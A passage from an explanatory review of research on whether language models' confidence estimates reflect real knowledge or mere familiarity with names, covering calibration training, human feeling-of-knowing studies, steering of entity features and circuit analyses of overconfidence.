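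| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Combined reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The confidence estimates improved with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the combined reward got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% for the other model. On the new sets it was slightly more accurate, at 56.2% compared with 53.9%.

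Its AUROC hardly fell on new kinds of question, but its calibration transferred less well. The ECE of 0.21 is large, and the Brier score of 0.21 is only a little better than the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting 50%. The classifier and the probe did worse than that on the new sets.

Training on mathematics gave weaker results. The model's AUROC was 0.67 on mathematics, well below the classifier's 0.78, and 0.60 on other kinds of questions. A short stage of supervised training beforehand raised the model's AUROCs to 0.78 and 0.66, but accuracy on the other questions dropped to 43.8%.

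Damani and colleagues suggest that confidence transferred better with the combined reward because the model writes out an analysis of its uncertainty, has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training, and can use the same internal representations that produced the answer. The written analysis seems to help a little, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on new datasets from 0.21 to 0.26, while asking the correctness-only model to write one lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39.

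The training data may also have rewarded attention to the prompt more than self-knowledge, because any careful reader can notice that a key paragraph is missing. This can't explain the results on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, but it makes what the model learned harder to determine.

Later studies report similar improvements. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that training on mathematics improved calibration in Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B while maintaining or improving accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the original model was highly confident in most of its wrong answers, and training substantially lowered its confidence in wrong answers. The paper concludes that training does more than rescale confidence scores.

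That may be true, but a shortcut would also lower confidence in wrong answers. In the earlier worked example, a model that switched from a confidence of 0.9 on every answer to the fame score would lower its average confidence to 0.32 on wrong answers, but only to 0.68 on right ones. Comparing the trained scores with those of a predictor given only the question would show how much of the improvement such cues could explain. A brief search found no reinforcement-learning study that makes this comparison. The classifiers and the probe that Damani and colleagues used all had access to the answer as well as the question.

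Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the confidence depends on more than the question. They had the trained model answer each question several times and took two majority votes, one counting all answers equally and one weighting each answer by its stated confidence. If confidence depended only on the question, all answers to a question would have the same weight and the two votes would always agree. But the weighted vote was more accurate on average across the seven question sets.

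The extra information could still come from the written reasoning and the answer, which another model could read just as well. Some models may not use even this text. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* cites a 2025 method called ADVICE, whose developers attribute overconfidence partly to models ignoring their own answers when they state their confidence. If so, the confidence can only reflect the question and the model's state after reading it.

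## Experiments that vary familiarity and knowledge separately

Familiarity and knowledge are hard to separate in studies of trained models because the two usually rise together. In the worked example, they agree on 800 of the 1,000 questions, with 400 right answers about famous entities and 400 wrong ones about obscure entities. Only the other 200 questions could show whether a confidence score follows familiarity or knowledge.

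Statistical controls can remove the effect of familiarity only to the extent that researchers can measure it. If training on text from a fan forum has made a model both more familiar with a film and more likely to know its director, an analysis that controls for sitelinks will attribute any extra confidence to knowledge, even if familiarity caused all of it.

An experiment can change a model's familiarity with an entity while holding its knowledge of that entity steady, or the reverse. To raise familiarity alone, researchers could train a model on extra festival listings that include a film's title but never its director. To add only knowledge of who directed the film, they could replace a sentence about its running time with one that names the director, so that the title appears as often as before.

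### What people judge by

Psychologists met the same problem in studying the feeling of knowing, a person's sense that memory holds an answer they have not recalled. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, describes two kinds of explanation. In the first, an internal monitor detects whether memory holds the answer, much as a computer can look up a file's name in a directory without opening the file. In the second, people infer this from cues, such as the topic. Koriat (1995) gives the example of a person thinking "I know very little about South Africa".

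Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on arithmetic problems with two-digit numbers, such as 23 × 27. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, describe the procedure. Participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it, which was not enough time to find the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin a retrieved answer or 20 seconds to begin a calculated one, and correct retrievals earned far more points.

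Reder and Ritter separately varied how often whole arithmetic problems and their parts appeared. The feeling of knowing seemed to rise with knowing the answer, but the frequency of the parts predicted it better than the frequency of the whole problems. In some trials they kept the two numbers and switched the operator, so someone who had practised 23 + 27 might see 23 × 27. Participants didn't know the answers to the switched problems, but they were just as likely to think they did as with the originals.

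Participants may also have mistaken a switched problem for the original and begun to recall the original's answer, so that they were judging by an answer that came to mind, even though it was wrong. To rule this out, Schunn and colleagues raised familiarity without supplying any answer. They showed each problem 7, 14 or 28 times and used special problems in a quarter of the trials. On five of every seven showings of a special problem, the screen went blank as soon as the participant had chosen to retrieve or calculate.

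The 20 participants in the analysis knew the answers to only 9.6% of the special problems, compared with 25.9% of the ordinary ones. But Schunn and colleagues found that participants chose retrieval equally often for both types when they had spent the same total time on the problems. Participants' choices were still accurate overall. When a participant chose retrieval for one problem and calculation for another, and could retrieve only one of the answers in time, it was the answer to the problem chosen for retrieval more than 90% of the time. Familiarity was a good guide because most problems participants had seen often were ones they had also answered often.

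Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, varied how familiar a cue was and how easily its target could be recalled in the same experiments. Participants learned pairs of words, a cue and a target. They produced some of the targets themselves and read the others, which made the targets they produced easier to recall. They had also rated half of the cues for pleasantness, which made those cues more familiar. Producing the target improved recall but didn't affect the feeling of knowing, while rating the cue increased the feeling of knowing but didn't affect recall. However, in a third experiment, which used general knowledge questions, making either the cue or the target more familiar after a first attempt at recall increased the feeling of knowing. Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) also tried to separate the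 two factors, using repeated cues.

Koriat's own account is that people judge whether they know something by how much comes to mind, whether or not it is right. In his first experiment, 30 students saw a string of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second and then named colours for 18 seconds. They reported as many of the letters as they could, earning a point for each correct letter but nothing if any was wrong. They then rated their chances of picking the string out of eight options before trying to pick it.

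| Letters reported | Average rating (0 to 100) | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Koriat then compared strings for which students had reported the same number of correct letters. When students had also reported more wrong letters, their ratings tended to be higher (in 19 of 20 comparisons) and their recognition tended to be worse (in 15 of 19). The ratings predicted recognition well because 88.8% of all the letters reported were correct.

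Koriat didn't control how many wrong letters came to mind, so this part of the evidence is correlational. The scoring also gave students a reason to hold back any letter they doubted, so a strong feeling of knowing may have led them to report more letters, rather than the letters strengthening the feeling. But Koriat cites an earlier study of his that points the same way. People matched English antonyms with antonyms in foreign languages, and their ratings rose with accuracy on items that most people got right and fell with accuracy on items that most got wrong. Yax and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models on medical questions, where trained confidence was high for wrong options that the model chose consistently.

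Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that both accounts are right at different times. Familiarity with the question acts early, and the amount that comes to mind matters later, if the question is familiar enough. If language models worked in a similar way, a score taken before the answer, such as P(IK), would depend more on familiarity than one taken afterwards. The human findings don't guarantee this, but similar experiments could test it in models.

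### Real and invented names

The simplest way to change a model's familiarity with an entity is to change the entity's name. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measured how far text in the prompt could sway a model's answers about real and fake entities. Pythia-6.9b was significantly harder to sway about real entities than about fake ones on 73 of 122 open questions and 61 of 122 closed ones. The effect was especially strong for questions about a country's official language. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference between real and fake entities.

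Swapping a real country for a fake one doesn't separate familiarity from knowledge, because it removes the fact along with the familiar name. The study that makes this swap also doesn't measure confidence directly. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) ties familiarity to knowledge by definition, since it classifies a film as known or unknown by how accurately the model answers questions about its director, cast, release date and so on.

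*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a family of Polish language models on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 well-known names, 42 real but unknown ones and 42 invented ones in each category. The real but unknown names make the comparison more informative because they are closer than invented names to cases such as an obscure film, whose director the model may or may not have learned. Invented names can also differ from well-known ones in surface cues such as token count. Although the researchers roughly matched the lengths of the names in these two groups, the number of tokens in an athlete's name alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.68 in the smaller models and 0.61 in the larger ones.

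In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) trained probes to separate real entities from invented ones, then replaced the Polish question with an English one but kept the name the same. In the two model families tested this way, the probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC, so they were responding to the name and not to the language of the question.

A signal that separates real names from invented ones does not necessarily track how famous the real ones are. Brzezinka's probes separated the two in every model family, but their scores rose with popularity mainly in models adapted to Polish, where average rank correlations were 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11. Detectors that used the finished answer also predicted errors better on average than the familiarity probe, so familiarity did not capture everything that predicts a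 correct answer.

Familiarity is also of little use for telling true statements from false ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated models' familiarity with statements about city locations from the probability they gave to each statement's object. For Gemma-2-9b, the average was 0.181 for true statements and 0.187 for false ones, but only 0.019 for synthetic statements made up for the study. A confidence score based on this kind of familiarity would be low for made-up material but would not distinguish ordinary false statements from true ones.

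### The same answer from a different speaker

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used a tighter manipulation, although it varied neither familiarity nor knowledge. The researchers kept the question and answer the same and changed only who appeared to have given the answer, by placing it in either the model's or the user's turn of the conversation. They measured confidence as P(True), as a stated percentage, and as a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

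The table shows the average increase in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The first four rows are averages over six open models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3).

| Questions | P(True) | Stated percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
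| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, four options (GPT-5.2) | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The models differed widely. On four-option MMLU questions, the stated percentage rose by 35.4 points for Qwen3-30B and by only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

The paper suggests that a model trusts its own answer because it would otherwise have given a different one. That can't be the whole explanation on the four-option questions, since the researchers presented each option as the model's own answer, and the model would have chosen at most one of them. Confidence across the four options should add up to 100%, but it totaled between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

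The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage, one version of the prompt referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", and the opening instructions also differed. A cleaner test would change only the speaker.

Neither fame nor stored facts can explain the difference, whatever the mechanism. Training the model's confidence on its own answers might correct much of the excess simply by lowering every score, without using any knowledge.

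### A two-by-two experiment

To separate the effects of familiarity and knowledge on trained confidence, researchers need all four combinations of a familiar or unfamiliar entity and a fact that the model has or hasn't learned. They have to teach the fact through training, because any reader of a prompt containing the fact would learn it, as with the hints that raised P(IK).

One design would use 800 invented films, randomly divided into four groups of 200. Researchers would continue training a model on documents written to the following plan.

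| Group | Documents with the title | Documents that also name the director |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, taught | 100 | 10 |
| Familiar, not taught | 100 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, taught | 10 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar, not taught | 10 | 0 |

Random assignment removes question-side information. Every question has the same form and no film is famous, so a second model that never saw the documents should do no better than chance at predicting which questions the first will get right. The directors' names should be equally common in both taught groups and too varied to guess. The researchers would also need to check that the model answers equally well in the two taught groups, since 90 other documents about a film could make its director easier or harder to recall. If accuracy differed, they could adjust the number of documents that name the director.

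The confidence training would come next, using only questions about real entities, for which fame and knowledge usually go together. Including the invented films would teach the model how the groups differ and spoil the test.

Suppose the model treats the familiar films as famous, and answers correctly about the taught films and wrongly about the others. Based on the worked example, with its 10% detector, a model that had learned the best score from each kind of information would then give these average confidences.

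| What confidence uses | Familiar, taught | Familiar, not taught | Unfamiliar, taught | Unfamiliar, not taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Familiarity only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The detector only | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Familiarity and the detector | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

The two middle columns matter most. A model that uses only familiarity is far more confident about the directors it never learned than about those it did. Familiar numbers similarly misled Reder and Ritter's participants. A model with the detector is more confident about the directors it learned.

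The last row shows how large a legitimate effect of familiarity could be. Even the best forecaster with this detector is 0.28 more confident about familiar films, whether or not it learned the director. Learning the director adds 0.53. Researchers could also compute the AUROC separately for familiar and unfamiliar films, as in the worked example, to check whether confidence depends on anything beyond familiarity.

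If confidence follows output consistency, it could be high or low for the untaught films, since the model may give different directors across samples or repeat one wrong name. The researchers would therefore need to sample several answers per question and compare the untaught films for which the answers vary with those for which they don't. They could also test mere association by adding the producer's name to some of the documents for untaught films. If the model's confidence follows co-occurrence, it would then name the producer as the director with high confidence.

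Existing language-model studies cover parts of this design. Studies that compare famous names with invented ones cover only the first and last columns, for which explanations based on familiarity and on knowledge predict the same result. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* compares learned and unlearned facts about similarly obscure entities, which correspond to the two unfamiliar groups. Comparisons between checkpoints, like those of Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, usually vary familiarity and knowledge together.

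None of these studies deliberately makes an entity familiar to the model while withholding the fact being asked about. The surname experiment by Wang, Dong and colleagues comes closest, but it didn't vary how often the models had seen a name. Asking about minor details of famous people's lives would be an easy substitute for withholding facts about familiar entities, but it also changes the question, and someone who knows nothing about the model could guess that such questions are hard.

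## Entity recognition and confidence signals inside the network

Researchers can make an entity more familiar to a model by adding training documents about it. If the network has an internal signal of familiarity, they can also change that signal directly while keeping the question the same. They have found signals that affect whether a model answers or declines and how much confidence it states, but so far only in models without confidence training.

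### Features and steering

A model's activations at one layer are a list of thousands of numbers, and single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed direction the autoencoder has learned, and each a is the strength of that direction in the current text. The autoencoder has far more directions than x has numbers, but its training penalises strengths above zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers call these directions features and label them by looking at the text that activates them.

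Steering strengthens a feature by adding more of its direction to the activations:

x_new = x + αd,

where α sets the size of the change. If the model then behaves differently, and adding random directions of the same size has no such effect, later layers must respond to that direction in particular.

### Features for known and unknown entities

*Do I Know This Entity?* looked for a familiarity signal in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers discarded the rest.

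For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known ones. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, so that it had to work for cities as well as films. They chose a feature for unknown entities in the same way. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the feature for known entities was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the feature for unknown entities was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers, roughly where Ashuach and colleagues saw a self-prediction advantage appear.

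The researchers then steered the chat versions of the models, which developers had trained to decline some questions. Strengthening the unknown feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but answered it after this steering.

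These interventions were very large, with the added vector about twice as long as the activation vector it changed. This may push a network into states that no ordinary text produces. The effects were also weaker in the two larger models.

Steering these features also changes recall. Some attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens) carry facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. Steering therefore can't isolate the effect of familiarity, because it also changes how much of the model's knowledge about the entity reaches the answer.

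One test came close to measuring stated confidence by having the model answer "yes" or "no" to whether it was sure it knew a given entity. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown feature made "yes" less likely for known entities, and strengthening the known feature made it slightly more likely for unknown ones. But the question was about the entity as a whole, and under the study's definition a film can count as known even if the model hasn't learned who directed it.

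The researchers also searched for features that separated right answers from wrong ones, using activations from the end of the question and excluding refusals. The best feature in an earlier Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that police had not released someone's condition. This feature is a better candidate for detecting missing facts, but the result is only a correlation, and popularity could account for much of it. In the earlier calculation for GPT-3, popularity alone gave an AUROC of about 0.70.

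### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe a way to follow many features at once. They train interpretable components to imitate parts of a model, then graph how features affect one another on a single prompt. A companion paper applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. The graph suggested that the model refuses by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

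Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words of uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But the graph evidently leaves out part of the mechanism, because strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity.

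The case most relevant to shortcuts involves a familiar person and an unknown fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline as well.

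To decide whether to answer, the model had to judge whether it could recall a paper by Karpathy, and it seems to have relied partly on recognising his name. Recognition is usually good enough, because a model that recognises Michael Jordan almost certainly knows his sport. But Karpathy is like the familiar, untaught films in the experiment proposed earlier, and the model behaved as if it had learned the fact.

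This evidence comes from one prompt, and the researchers offer their explanation as a possibility. Activity was weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, but Karpathy is less famous and the model also lacked the fact, so either could explain the difference. A fairer comparison would use a researcher as familiar as Karpathy whose paper the model could name. The model also refused to answer, so the case doesn't show what probability it would have stated.

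### Errors built on real associations

A model trained on text that often mentions Barack Obama alongside Chicago may wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such errors resemble correct recall inside the network because the model uses its stored information about the entity in both cases.

The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions based on Wikidata facts. To classify each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the entity's name and measured how much its probabilities for the next token changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

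They then tested how well various signals separated correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

| Signal | Correct answers and unassociated errors | Correct answers and associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the entity's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
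| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, so popularity could explain most of the probes' success on this comparison. Page views did not help separate correct answers from associated errors, where the best probe still scored 0.69. Popularity can't explain that score, but the type of fact requested might, because activations at the end of a prompt also encode the question.

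Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. Their sorting rule guarantees part of this pattern, because an error counts as associated only if the answer depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. They acknowledge this for the attention results and point to measurements not used in the sorting. For instance, the activation vectors at the entity's name were about equally long for correct answers and associated errors, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in the middle layers.

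Associated errors were much more common for popular entities. In the lowest of three popularity bands, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the highest band, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors on the least popular entities and 29% on the most popular. Even for the most popular entities, most errors were unassociated, which probes detect well.

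Cheang and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles confidence training. They trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It therefore refused questions with associated errors no more often than questions it had answered correctly, as one would expect if it had learned to judge familiarity. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions with such errors only to 33%.

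A trained confidence score could fail in the same way, but Cheang and colleagues didn't test stated confidence, so their experiment doesn't show that it would. Their model had to learn a yes-or-no behaviour from 2,000 examples, whereas confidence training can reward small differences in probability and often uses far more data.

### Recall, name-based guesses and random guesses

A model may correctly complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has learned about the author or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies had used as examples of recall. They judged that the model probably relied on cues such as the form of a name for 510 of them. In a separate count, they found 365 about subjects so obscure that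 the model had probably not memorised the facts.

Saynova and colleagues built cleaner sets of examples for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of a prompt. For name-based guesses, they used invented people, so the model had no facts to recall, and kept confident predictions that matched a cue, such as "South Korea" for a Korean-sounding name. For exact recall, they kept confident, correct answers about well-known subjects without such cues. Random guesses were predictions of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that didn't persist across rewordings.

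The invented people show that a model can answer consistently about someone it knows nothing about. GPT-2 XL produced 8,352 examples of confident, name-based prediction from 1,868 invented subject-and-fact combinations. A confidence score based on output consistency would be high for these examples. The surname experiment by Wang, Dong and colleagues produced the same problem through training.

Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing to compare the processes behind these predictions. They corrupted the representation of the subject's name, then restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time and measured how much of the prediction returned. The middle layers at the end of the name were important for exact recall, while late layers at the end of the prompt were critical for both kinds of guess. In principle, then, a confidence score could distinguish a recalled fact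 from a guess based on the sound of a name.

However, the examples of exact recall all involved well-known subjects, while the name-based guesses all involved invented ones, so the different patterns might reflect familiarity with the subject instead of recall of the fact. The middle-layer pattern also appeared in ordinary Wikipedia sentences, where the model wasn't completing a fact, which fits that explanation. A second method, which follows the flow of information between tokens, did distinguish exact recall from ordinary sentences.

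These name-based guesses differ from the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied. A model can guess that somebody with a Korean-sounding name lives in South Korea without being familiar with the person, so a familiarity signal could give the guess low confidence. The same signal would give high confidence to an error that links Obama's birth to Chicago, because that error depends on familiarity with Obama.

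### Whether confidence drives abstention

A model could decline questions about unfamiliar names without estimating its chance of being right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects the decision to decline. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each and measured its confidence as the rescaled probability of the option it chose. GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly. When they repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain, it abstained 56.6% of the time.

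They compared four predictors of abstention. Pseudo-R² is a rough measure of how well each one fits, with higher values meaning a better fit.

| Predictor | What it measured | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability of the option chosen in the first round | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options reordered | 0.019 |
| Question embedding | Ten numbers summarising the question's meaning and structure | 0.017 |
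| Retrieval score | Overlap in meaning between the question and text retrieved from outside sources | 0.005 |

When all four predictors were included in one statistical model, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any other. This is good evidence that GPT-4o doesn't base its decision to abstain on the question's topic alone.

The comparison doesn't show what the confidence was based on. It tests only whether other cues affect abstention independently of confidence, so the result would look the same if fame raised confidence, which then reduced abstention. None of the predictors measured entity popularity, and ten numbers can hold little information about individual names. The difficulty score was also based on GPT-4o's accuracy, so it reflects the model's knowledge as well as anything an outsider could see in the question.

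GPT-4o also made limited use of its confidence. It got 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer right, only 5.4 points more than when it had to answer every question. On separate questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If the AUROC were the same here, answering only the 434 questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of at least 81%. The prompt may have contributed to the poor selection by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

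Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence in a separate step. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they accounted for the answer probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Abstention therefore seems to depend on more than the answer probabilities.

The causal test involved steering Gemma 3 27B. The steering direction was the difference between the model's average activations on two groups of questions it had answered correctly: 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which that preference was weak. At full strength, the added vector was 6% as long as the activation vector, compared with about 200% for the entity features in Gemma 2.

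On 500 new questions, steering changed the abstention rate from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that right answers rose from about 99 to 250 and wrong ones from about 68 to 215. The direction mostly controlled how readily the model answered, and had little effect on how well it selected the questions it could get right.

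An analysis of the pathways attributed 67.1% of steering's effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how the model converted confidence into a decision. But the measure of the shift in confidence was the change in the highest answer probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma picked whichever option had the highest probability, so this measure is nearly the same as the decision. The analysis therefore can't show that steering changed Gemma's estimate of being right rather than its general readiness to answer.

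### Confidence in whatever answer the model gave

*Wired for Overconfidence* studied the confidence that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B stated, as a number from 0 to 99, after answering a question. The researchers measured each model's preference for high numbers over low ones just before it wrote the number. When the answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and measured the preference again.

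To find the source of overconfidence, researchers selected cases in which inserting the true answer sharply reduced the preference for high confidence. They traced the difference to a small group of components, mainly in the middle and late layers. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference.

The researchers next tested whether this circuit responded to truth. On PopQA questions, they replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of text. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen had answered "architect".

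| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | "board game" | −8.68 |

The preference fell by about the same amount whether the replacement was true, false or absurd, and the four tests found mostly the same components. The circuit raises confidence in the model's own answer. The published overlap implies that it shares only three of its ten most important components with the circuit that retrieves the answer.

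This pattern fits confidence based on output consistency, because the model was more likely to give its original wrong answer than any replacement. Trained confidence behaved similarly on Yax and colleagues' medical questions.

However, this result applies only to a selected set of errors, because the researchers had excluded cases in which inserting the true answer raised confidence. When they traced those cases separately, they found a different circuit that shared none of the ten most important components with the first. The models may therefore have another pathway that responds better to truth. The study shows that one circuit is insensitive to truth, but not that stated confidence as a whole is.

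Steering against the overconfidence direction reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.020 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. This may have happened only because the model's confidence scores fell overall. A model that is right 20% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.16 if it gave every answer 20% confidence. Platt scaling, which adjusts confidence scores without using the model's internals, reduced ECE to 0.008. Steering was evaluated with ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC, so the results don't show whether it helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

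### What steering leaves open

Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour. Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model normally depends on it. For example, Gemma refused less often after researchers removed its unknown-entity direction. Neither test establishes what the direction represents, which depends on the examples researchers used to find it.

In the worked example, 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers are about famous entities. Suppose familiarity adds a vector f to the activations and holding the fact adds a vector k. A researcher looking for a knowledge direction might subtract the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. The result would be

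(k + 0.8f) − 0.2f = k + 0.6f.

Steering with this vector adds familiarity as well as knowledge. If a model's confidence depended only on familiarity, steering would still raise it, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that confidence depends on knowledge. Computing the vector only from questions about equally familiar entities would cancel the familiarity component and leave the knowledge component. The known and unknown entities in *Do I Know This Entity?* differ in both familiarity and how much the model knows about them, so that study's known-entity direction could be any mixture of the two.

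How far these results apply to trained confidence depends on which signals the training uses. Chat training seems to have repurposed an existing familiarity signal, since the entity directions that autoencoders found in Gemma's base model also controlled refusals in the chat model. Confidence training could use that signal too, which would improve the model's scores. It could also use output consistency or a detector for the particular fact. None of the steering experiments tested a model after confidence training.

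Steering a familiarity feature in a model with trained confidence would be informative, but a rise in confidence wouldn't prove a shortcut, because familiarity is also legitimate evidence. Researchers would have to check whether the rise is larger than the reliability of the model's own familiarity detector justifies. They would also have to check that steering didn't change the model's answers, because in Gemma the same features affected how much the model could recall.
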